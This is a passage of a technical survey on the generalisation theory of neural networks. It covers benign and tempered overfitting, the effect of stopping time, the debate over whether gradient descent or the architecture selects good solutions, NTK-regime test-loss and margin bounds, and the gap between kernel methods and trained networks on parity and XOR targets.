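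With $n=1{,}000$, $\sigma^2=1$, $\lambda=0.001$ and 100,000 irrelevant features, fitting the noise adds 0.01 to the test error and the reduced weight on $s$ adds 0.008, on top of an unavoidable error of 1. With 2,000 irrelevant features, the approximation is too rough. The exact error from fitting pure noise, $\sigma^2 n/(p-n-1)$, is then about 1, which doubles the test error. Overfitting is benign if $p$ grows faster than $n$ while $p\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$, tempered if $p/n$ stays fixed above 1, and catastrophic if $p$ exceeds $n$ by only a constant. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2019) derives the general condition for benign overfitting, which requires very many unimportant directions compared with $n$ that together carry little variance.

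The example also assumes that the label is linear in the features, with independent noise. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that without this assumption, the smallest-weight solution generally does not converge to the best linear predictor, so benign overfitting should not be expected. For kernel regression, Mallinar and co-workers found that the type of overfitting depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. Overfitting is tempered if they fall as a power of their rank, catastrophic if they fall faster than any power, and benign only if they fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. In experiments, deep networks of the kind used in practice showed tempered overfitting.

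Later proofs cover ReLU networks in restricted settings. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) finds that overfitting in two-layer classifiers is tempered for one-dimensional inputs and, under further assumptions, benign in high dimensions.

How badly a network overfits can also depend on the loss used to measure its test error. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) analyses the smallest-weight two-layer network that interpolates noisy one-dimensional data. Overfitting was tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error. For both to hold, the network must make very large errors on a small share of inputs, like the spiked predictor in the three-point example.

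*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel et al., 2024) shows that, for deep networks with binary weights, the test error is close to $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ if each label is flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$. A predictor that is itself wrong at rate $\varepsilon$ would have this error, because it disagrees with a noisy label when exactly one of the two is wrong. With 10% of labels flipped, the error is about 18%, while the best possible is 10%.

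### When training stops

The whole cost of fitting noise arises late in training if the network starts with small weights. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied the network

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

with both layers trained by gradient flow. The inputs are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and the label is a nonlinear function of a single hidden direction, plus noise. The ratio $n/(md)$ stays fixed as everything grows, and in their main example it is 0.3, so the network has more weights than examples.

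The course of training depends on the training time $t$ (step size times number of steps, up to a constant) relative to the width $m$. The initial output weights $a_i$ do not depend on $m$.

1. While $t$ is of order 1, the hidden units turn towards the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and in the simplest case both approach the noise level, the lowest error possible.
2. While $t$ is much larger than 1 but much smaller than $m$, the training error falls slowly. The test error stays roughly constant and the gap remains small.
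3. Once $t$ is of order $m$, the output weights grow to order $\sqrt m$ and the training error goes to zero. The test error rises to that of a kernel method, because the hidden units lose their alignment with the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

The size of the output weights explains the delay. By a 1996 theorem of Bartlett, the network's ability to match random noise is at most a constant times the average output weight times $\sqrt{d/n}$. When $n$ is proportional to $md$, this bound becomes a constant times the average output weight divided by $\sqrt m$. The network therefore cannot interpolate noise until its output weights are of order $\sqrt m$, and they grow slowly. A network that starts with output weights of that order skips most of the first stage, and its test error levels off at roughly that of the best linear approximation to the target,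 or worse.

Montanari and Urbani derive the three-stage picture by applying dynamical mean field theory, a technique from statistical physics, to a Gaussian approximation of the network. Simulations of real two-layer networks trained with SGD agree with this picture, though the derivation is not a full proof. They rigorously prove a weaker result, that the gap is at most a constant times $(a_0+a_1t)^2/\sqrt m$, where $a_0$ bounds the initial output weights and $a_1$ is another constant. This guarantees a small gap only while $t$ is well below $m^{1/4}$. For a width of 10,000, ignoring constants, the proof covers times up to about 10, while the physics calculation places overfitting at about 10,000.

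In this model, the network with zero training loss has a higher test loss than the one gradient flow passed through earlier. Overfitting starts later in larger networks if $n/(md)$ is fixed.

### Does gradient descent or the architecture choose?

In suggesting algorithm-dependent analyses, Du and colleagues presume that the algorithm selects good solutions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) questioned this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, draws all the weights at random until they fit the training data.

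Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 examples from two classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Some weight settings classify all the training examples correctly but 10,000 test examples wrongly. But the networks found by guess and check did about as well on the test set as SGD-trained networks with similar normalised training loss. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that do not. They also found that SGD does much better when the losses are not matched, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

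Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced most of the agreement between SGD and guess and check to SGD's starting point. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. With weights this large, the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies the training set correctly, so the gradients vanish and SGD stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training examples. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy from this start and guess and check averaged 82.8%. SGD reached 96.3% from a standard, smaller start. Guess and check did not change, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not alter its classifications. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved almost all of them. Wider networks improved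 SGD and left guess and check about the same, while deeper ones made guess and check worse and either made SGD worse or left it unchanged.

Sampling becomes impractically slow beyond a few dozen examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids this slowdown with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The paper applies it to networks with binary weights and up to 600 training examples from all ten classes. The test accuracies below are for its base network. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training set.

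| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grows from 30 to 600 examples, the advantage of gradient descent shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST, and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles the earlier results, because the algorithm matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They cite Yang and co-workers, who found that with larger training sets, typical networks that fit the data often matched or beat SGD. The ratio of error rates, however, rises on MNIST, where the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples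 and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiments also differ greatly from ordinary training because they use binary weights and only 600 images.

Guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits the training set, can find networks that generalise. Let $q$ be the probability that one random draw fits the training set, so that guess and check tries about $1/q$ networks. A network with test error above $r$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-r)^n\le e^{-rn}$. If $r$ is well above $\log(1/q)/n$, it is unlikely that any of the $1/q$ candidates fits the training set and has test error above $r$. The test error is therefore likely to be small when $\log(1/q)$ is much smaller than $n$.

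In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), Buzaglo and co-workers used this idea for data that a narrow "teacher" network labels without noise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ reproduces the target. A larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$ can contain a copy of it. Roughly speaking, only the weights leading into the copy's units are constrained, about $wWD$ out of $W^2D$, and the rest can take almost any value. Many weight settings therefore compute the target. Madhow and Wang prove that a uniformly random interpolating network errs on a share of inputs of order

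$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $w=5$, $d=2$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, this is $100{,}000/n$, although the network has about ten million weights. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, their bound becomes of order $W\varepsilon$. That is tempered in form, but it says nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/W$.

Other results go against the volume hypothesis, at least for wide networks. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices must recover a low-rank matrix from too few measurements. They prove that guess and check generalises worse as the width grows, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well in such problems. But in the linear case with normalised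 weights, guess and check becomes perfect as the depth grows.

The dispute has no general answer so far, and the evidence on width is mixed. Peleg and Hein find no effect, Pakman and colleagues find an improvement, and Alexander and colleagues prove a decline. The architecture can account for good test performance when a small network explains the data and there are enough examples. In the small-data experiments and in wide matrix factorisation, gradient descent has an advantage over random selection that an analysis of the algorithm needs to explain.

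### The conditional that survives

Gradient descent that reaches low training loss also reaches low test loss under assumptions of four kinds.

- **Target function.** The labels must depend on the inputs in a way that the architecture can express economically, such as through a small network or a single hidden direction. A useful bound must contain some quantity that is small for such targets and large for random labels.
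- **Data.** There must be enough examples for the complexity of the target. If the labels are noisy and training continues to interpolation, the test loss approaches its minimum only if the fitted noise spreads over many directions that hardly affect predictions.
- **Initialisation.** The starting weights must be random rather than fitted to other labels. If the network is to learn features, they must also be small enough that the output does not have to be unlearned first.
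- **Stopping time.** Training must last long enough to learn the target. With noisy labels it should usually end before the network interpolates, which in Montanari and Urbani's model leaves a window that widens with the network.

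## Test-loss guarantees in the kernel regime

The convergence theorems hold for any labels, so a bound on the test loss has to depend on the labels. In the kernel regime, the bound depends on how far the weights must move from their random initialisation to fit the labels.

### A bound from the distance travelled

Arora and colleagues proved the first clean version for the two-layer ReLU network of the earlier sections, with fixed output weights and inputs of length 1. The infinite-width kernel matrix from the convergence proof has the closed form

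$$\mathbf{H}^\infty_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\,\bigl(\pi-\arccos(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)\bigr)}{2\pi},$$

so every diagonal entry is $\tfrac12$. Take a loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and never changes by more than the prediction does, such as the absolute error capped at 1. If gradient descent trains a wide enough network until it fits the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

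$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\,\bigl(\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}\bigr)^{1/2}+r_n.$$

The remainder $r_n$ is of order $\sqrt{\log(n/\lambda_0\delta)/n}$, where $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{H}^\infty$. The constant in the main term depends on how the kernel is normalised. With $\mathbf{K}=2\mathbf{H}^\infty$, which has ones on its diagonal, the main term is $2\sqrt{\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}/n}$. The width does not appear in the bound, but the theorem requires a width polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$, and starting weights small enough that the initial output is negligible.

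The proof first finds the distance. Let $\mathbf{g}_i$ be the gradient of the network's output on input $\mathbf{x}_i$ at the start of training. In the kernel regime, a total weight change $\Delta$ changes the prediction on $\mathbf{x}_i$ by $\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\Delta$. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the $\mathbf{g}_i$, so $\Delta=\sum_i c_i\mathbf{g}_i$ for some coefficients $\mathbf{c}$. Since $\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j\approx\mathbf{H}^\infty_{ij}$, fitting the labels requires $\mathbf{H}^\infty\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{y}$, and then

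$$\|\Delta\|^2=\mathbf{c}^\top\mathbf{H}^\infty\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

Arora and colleagues show that gradient descent moves the real network's weights no farther than the shortest weight change that fits the labels in the linearised model, up to an error that vanishes as the width grows and the initial weights shrink.

The next step bounds the gap for all networks within a distance $B$ of the start. It uses the Rademacher complexity of this set, which is the average, over random signs $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$, of the largest value of $\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i f(\mathbf{x}_i)$ that any network in the set achieves. A standard theorem says that the gap is at most twice this complexity, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The weight change that best matches the signs points along $\sum_i\varepsilon_i\mathbf{g}_i$ and achieves $\frac Bn\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\mathbf{g}_i\|$.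 The cross terms average to zero, and each $\mathbf{g}_i$ has squared length $\tfrac12$, so the complexity is at most

$$\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\frac n2}=\frac{B}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

Setting $B$ to the distance travelled and doubling the result gives the main term of the bound. Because the training loss is zero, this bound on the gap between training and test loss also bounds the test loss. Stability arguments later gave the same quantity.

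### Two label vectors with very different bounds

Two training inputs $3.3°$ apart have a kernel matrix $\mathbf{H}^\infty$ with eigenvectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01 respectively. The quantity $\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ equals $1/\lambda$ when the label vector $\mathbf{y}$ has length 1 and lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so it is about 1 for labels along $(1,1)$ and 100 for labels along $(1,-1)$.

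| Labels | Eigenvalue | $\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ | Distance travelled | Examples needed for a main term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 20,000 |

The weights must move ten times as far to fit opposite labels on two nearly identical inputs. The last column holds $\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ fixed as the training set grows. With only two examples, the main terms are 1 and 10, which are too large to give a useful bound on the test loss.

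Keeping that value constant is a strong condition on the labels. If $n$ labels all have size 1, the label vector has length $\sqrt n$, and along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ the main term is $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. This term shrinks only if $\lambda$ grows with $n$. But the eigenvalues sum to $n/2$, so only a few of them can be a fixed share of $n$, and the label vector must lie almost entirely along those few eigenvectors for the value to stay constant.

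On two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR images, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels line up with the top eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent therefore fits the true labels faster. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the main term of the bound and the test error rose roughly together.

### Which labels the bound covers

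For labels of the form $(\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf{x})^p$, where $\boldsymbol\beta$ is a unit vector and $p$ is 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}}$ is at most $3p$, whatever the sample size. Reducing the main term of the test-loss bound to 0.1 then takes 1,800 examples for $p=1$, 7,200 for $p=2$ and 180,000 for $p=10$. The result also covers sums of such terms, including quadratic functions and $\cos(\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\mathbf{x})-1$.

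This kernel has no features for cubes or higher odd powers. With $u=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}'$, it equals $\tfrac u4+\tfrac{1}{2\pi}u\arcsin u$, and $u\arcsin u$ contains only even powers of $u$.

The bound is vacuous for random labels. If each label is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average of $\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of $\mathbf{H}^\infty$. The eigenvalues sum to $n/2$, so their inverses sum to at least $2n$, with equality when every eigenvalue is $\tfrac12$. The square of the bound's main term therefore averages at least 4, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

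A modest share of wrong labels has a similar effect. If each label of a $\pm1$ target flips with probability $p$, the same calculation shows that the average square of the main term is at least $16p(1-p)$ for every $n$. This value exceeds 1 once about 7% of labels are wrong. With fewer wrong labels, the bound still doesn't shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

The required width is a second weakness. It grows with $1/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* points out that $\lambda_0$ tends to zero as the training set grows.

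### Classification with a margin

For two-class problems, a different assumption removes $\lambda_0$ altogether. The standard loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf(\mathbf{x})})$ with $y=\pm1$, which is small when the output has the correct sign and a large magnitude.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, assume that the NTK features separate the classes. The assumption concerns rules $\mathbf{v}$ that assign to every possible starting weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ a vector $\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w})$ of length at most 1. Moving each hidden unit by $a_r\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w}_r)/\sqrt m$ gives a total weight change of length at most 1. To first order, and at large width, this changes the output on $\mathbf{x}$ by the average of $\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{x}$ over all units, with units that are off for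 $\mathbf{x}$ contributing zero. The features separate the classes with NTK margin $\gamma > 0$ if some rule $\mathbf{v}$ moves the output by at least $\gamma$ in the correct direction on every input.

A margin puts a good solution nearby. To reach a training loss of $\varepsilon$, the output needs a size of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and a weight change of length about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$ achieves it. Ji and Telgarsky show that gradient descent then gets there without any unit moving further than about $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt m)$. A Rademacher bound for networks this close to the start gives a misclassification rate of order

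$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for the step with the lowest training loss. The width needs to be of order $1/\gamma^8$ but grows only polylogarithmically with $n$.

The margin separates real structure from noise much as $\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{H}^\infty)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ does. With random labels on any training inputs, $\gamma$ is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9, so the bound is at least of order $\sqrt n$. Ji and Telgarsky's structured example is the noisy 2-XOR data. Up to scaling, the first two coordinates of an input are $(\pm1,0)$ with label $+1$ or $(0,\pm1)$ with label $-1$, and the other $d-2$ are random signs that carry no information about the label. No linear classifier separates the classes, but the NTK margin is at least $1/(60d)$.

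Such a margin gives a bound with the right kind of dependence, but its constants are too large to be useful. For $d=6$ the distribution has only 64 distinct inputs, yet with $\gamma=1/360$ the theorem requires more than $10^{16}$ examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%.

Cao and Gu extended these guarantees to deep networks in two 2019 papers. *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* proves that gradient descent reaches any desired test error $\varepsilon$ with about $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples if random features separate the data with a margin. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* reduces this to about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for SGD that makes a single pass over the data.

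Near the start, the network is almost linear in its weights, so the loss is almost convex. By a classical result for convex losses, the total loss SGD incurs along its path is then little more than that of any fixed set of weights near the start. Because SGD makes a single pass, each example is new when SGD uses it, so the loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the test loss and no complexity bound is necessary. For a network with $L$ layers, the average test error along the path is at most four times the training loss of the best tangent-feature model within a radius $R$, plus a term of order $LR/\sqrt n$. Increasing $R$ lowers the training loss but raises the other term. Choosing $R$ just large enough to fit the labels gives a bound of order $L\sqrt{\mathbf{y}^\top\boldsymbol\Theta^{-1}\mathbf{y}/n}$, where $\boldsymbol\Theta$ is the NTK matrix of all the layers together. This extends the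 two-layer bound to deep networks in which every layer trains, at a width of order $n^7$ or more.

None of these bounds falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The sharpest current result, from October 2025, falls as $1/n$. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* proves that the logistic test loss, averaged over the steps of gradient descent, is of order

$$\frac{L^6}{n\gamma^2}$$

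up to logarithmic factors. It assumes inputs on the unit sphere, a margin $\gamma$ for the initial gradients of all layers, a total training time (step size times number of steps) of order $n$, and a width of order $n^3L^{16}d/\gamma^8$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million examples, $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ is 0.1 while $1/(\gamma^2n)$ is 0.0001.

For smooth, non-negative losses, the gap between test and training loss has a sharper bound of roughly $\sqrt{\text{training loss}}\cdot\mathfrak{R}+\mathfrak{R}^2$ instead of $\mathfrak{R}$, where $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity. Here the training loss is close to zero and $\mathfrak{R}$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is of order $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

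The bound's dependence on $n$ and $\gamma$ is optimal up to logarithms, but its factor of $L^6$ equals a million for ten layers, and there is no evidence that the test loss of real networks grows this fast with depth. In the paper's experiment, two-layer networks of width 128 trained on 2-XOR data had a test loss of about $0.15\,d^2/n$. This agrees with $1/(n\gamma^2)$ for a margin of order $1/d$, even though the width is far below what the theorem requires.

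### Noisy regression and early stopping

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Regularization Matters* that earlier generalisation bounds in the kernel regime hold only when the input determines the label. They studied labels made by adding noise to a target function that the kernel can represent. If gradient descent runs long enough to interpolate these labels, the expected squared distance between a two-layer ReLU network and the target stays above a positive constant, however large the number of examples $n$. Stopping far too early also fails. Penalising large weights gives a squared error of order $n^{-d/(2d-1)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and a well-chosen stopping time achieves the same rate for the infinite-width kernel.

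Interpolating the training data need not harm generalisation when the labels are noise-free. *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD* (2021) proves that a two-layer network trained indefinitely on clean labels learns any Lipschitz function, one whose slope is bounded, at the optimal rate $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. For noisy labels, its proof requires early stopping. The rate is very slow when the input dimension $d$ is large. For $d=10$ it is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

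A more general theory describes a regression problem by two numbers. The smoothness $\beta$ of the target is larger when the target lies mostly along the kernel's top eigenfunctions, and $\beta=\tfrac12$ means that the kernel can represent the target with coefficients of finite total size. The capacity $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, with the $i$-th largest being of order $i^{-1/\gamma}$. **This $\gamma$ measures the kernel's capacity and has nothing to do with the margin $\gamma$ of the classification results.** The best excess risk that any method can guarantee for all problems with given $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which statisticians call the minimax rate, is of order

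$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}.$$

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove that deep ReLU networks attain this rate, up to logarithms, under GD or SGD. They assume $2\beta+\gamma>1$, inputs of length 1 and labels of size at most 1. The stopping time comes from a balance. For total training time $t$, the two main terms in the kernel's error are

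$$\frac{t^{\gamma}}{n}+\frac{1}{t^{2\beta}}.$$

The first term is the error from fitting noise, which grows with training time $t$, and the second is the error from the part of the target not yet learned. They are equal at $t=n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, $\gamma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$ examples, this is $t=100$, where each term is 0.01. Training ten times longer raises the first term to 0.1.

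Fitting every noisy label would take training time of at least order $n$, which is 10,000 here. The theorem therefore applies to a network that has not interpolated its training data, whereas Du and colleagues asked about networks with zero training loss.

The required width is polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $L$, but in the same example it is of order $n^{7.5}=10^{30}$, multiplied by a further $L^{14}$. For smooth activations, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* requires a width of only $n^{2.5}=10^{10}$ times $d$, but this is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

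Zhou and colleagues' claim that their rates are the first of this kind for deep ReLU networks needs qualifying, because Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had already proved in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions* that wide multilayer ReLU networks are minimax-optimal under gradient descent with early stopping. Earlier, *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020) obtained optimal rates for two-layer networks, at a width that Hu and colleagues describe as exponential in $n$.

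Li and colleagues also show that, for inputs in $d$ dimensions, the eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel fall as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$ at every depth and for general input distributions. The capacity is thus $d/(d+1)$, and extra layers do not improve the exponent in the rate. They point out a possible gap in the earlier proofs. A bound on the test loss requires the network to match the kernel method on all inputs simultaneously, but Hu and colleagues, among others, may have established the match only for one input at a time.

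### Why the comparison cannot favour the network

The proof by Zhou and colleagues connects the trained network $f$ to the true regression function $f_\rho$ through three intermediate predictors. These are the network's first-order expansion $f^{\text{lin}}$, gradient descent on the finite-width kernel, $g^m$, and gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel, $g$. Up to a constant,

$$\|f-f_\rho\|^2\;\lesssim\;\|f-f^{\text{lin}}\|^2+\|f^{\text{lin}}-g^m\|^2+\|g^m-g\|^2+\|g-f_\rho\|^2,$$

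where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean squared difference over new inputs. The three terms before the last vanish as the width grows. The last term is the error of the kernel method, so the bound on the network can never be smaller than the kernel's own error.

The same inequalities also work in the other direction. If $f$ and $g$ are close, their errors must be close:

$$\|g-f_\rho\|-\|f-g\|\;\le\;\|f-f_\rho\|\;\le\;\|g-f_\rho\|+\|f-g\|.$$

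For instance, if the kernel method is 0.30 from the truth and the network is within 0.01 of the kernel method, the network is between 0.29 and 0.31 from the truth. So at the widths the theorem requires, the network cannot do appreciably better than the kernel method, even on targets that the kernel method learns badly. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* uses the same comparison, with an explicit bound on $\|f-g\|^2$ of order $t^4/m$ for fixed depth and dimension, and presents it as a general way to transfer guarantees from kernel methods to networks.

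The rate is optimal over a class of targets that the kernel defines, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both refer to the kernel's eigenfunctions. Another method may learn much faster on a target outside this class, or on one with extra structure, such as dependence on a single hidden direction.

The margin theorems do not rely on the network tracking a kernel method step by step, but they assume that the network's initial gradients already separate the classes. A kernel classifier with those gradients as its features attains the same $1/(n\gamma^2)$ rate without training any features. Ji and Telgarsky left open whether gradient descent learns something beyond the NTK once the weights have moved far enough from their starting values.

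## What trained networks learn that a fixed kernel does not

A network in the kernel regime performs little better than its kernel. On some simple targets, a fixed kernel needs far more data than a network whose hidden weights change during training.

### Counting dimensions

A kernel method trained on $n$ examples returns a function of the form $\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$. The labels determine only the coefficients $\alpha_i$, so for given inputs the predictor lies in the span of the functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$ whatever the target. This space has at most $n$ dimensions, and *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short proof that no such space contains good approximations to many unrelated targets.

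Let $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$ be orthonormal targets, meaning that each has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be an orthonormal basis of the space. The smallest possible squared error on $\varphi_i$ is 1 minus the sum of its squared components along the basis. Averaged over the targets, this is

$$1-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2\;\ge\;1-\frac nN,$$

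because the squared components of a unit vector along orthonormal directions sum to at most 1. A kernel method with squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every target therefore needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)N$ examples.

The standard application is to parities, where the inputs are uniformly random vectors of $d$ signs and the label is the product of $k$ unknown coordinates. The $\binom dk$ possible targets are orthonormal. For $d=50$ and $k=5$ there are 2,118,760 of them, so a kernel method with 50,000 examples has an average squared error of at least 0.976, while always predicting zero gives 1. The convergence theorems apply to these examples, so a wide enough network in the kernel regime fits all 50,000 labels but predicts new ones hardly better than a constant. The labels are noiseless, and about $k\log d$ examples contain enough information to identify the target.

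The bound is an average over targets, so a kernel built around one particular parity could learn that parity at once. But the kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights does not change when the inputs are rotated or their coordinates reordered, so every set of $k$ coordinates is equally hard for it. Hsu adds that the bound holds even if the learner may choose the inputs before seeing any labels. Other algorithms with that freedom learn every parity in polynomial time, even from noisy labels.

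In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a similar limit for each individual target when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. With fewer than about $d^{\ell+1}$ examples, no rotation-invariant kernel beats the best polynomial of degree $\ell$. Learning a polynomial of degree $k$ with such a kernel therefore takes about $d^k$ examples, which is a million for a cubic in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. Depth does not help, because the NTK of a deep fully connected network is also rotation-invariant. In their simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, the tangent model of a two-layer network did no better on a cubic target than a constant prediction.

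Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, showed that random features cannot efficiently approximate some single ReLU units. If the inputs are $d$-dimensional Gaussian and the unit's weight vector has length $d^2$, the approximation needs either exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, showed that it needs exponentially many features however large the coefficients are. The length of the weight vector matters because random features can learn low-degree polynomials, but these do not approximate such a steep unit. Gradient methods learn single ReLU units easily, although the proofs usually leave out the bias term.

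The gap between trained networks and kernel methods widens for deeper targets. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, construct targets with $L$ layers that a trained network learns to very high accuracy from polynomially many examples. A kernel method needs at least $\tfrac1{1000}\binom{d}{2^{L-1}}$ examples to reach even a modest error, and this number grows faster than any polynomial in $d$ when $L$ increases with $d$.

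### The XOR of two coordinates

XOR, the parity of two coordinates, is the simplest case that shows how training the hidden layer helps. Let the label be $y=-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the two coordinates differ and $-1$ when they agree. The learning algorithm has no prior information about which two of the $d$ coordinates determine the label. By the counting argument, a kernel method needs at least $d(d-1)/4$ examples to reach a squared error of $\tfrac12$, which is 249,750 examples when $d=1{,}000$.

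The counting argument concerns squared error, and a predictor with a large squared error can still have the right sign. *Regularization Matters: Generalization and Optimization of Neural Nets v.s. their Induced Kernel* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the NTK also misclassifies inputs on noisy 2-XOR data, a close relative of XOR. With fewer than order $d^2$ examples, every classifier it can produce gets a constant share of inputs wrong. The NTK-margin guarantees hold with order $d^2$ examples, so they are the best possible for a kernel on these data.

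A network can represent XOR with four hidden units, since

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(x_1-x_2)+\sigma(x_2-x_1)-\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(-x_1-x_2)\bigr]=-x_1x_2$$

for every pair of signs. Wei and colleagues proved that the global minimum of the loss with a small penalty on the weights has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so order $d$ examples are enough. Their result does not show that gradient descent on a network of finite width finds this minimum.

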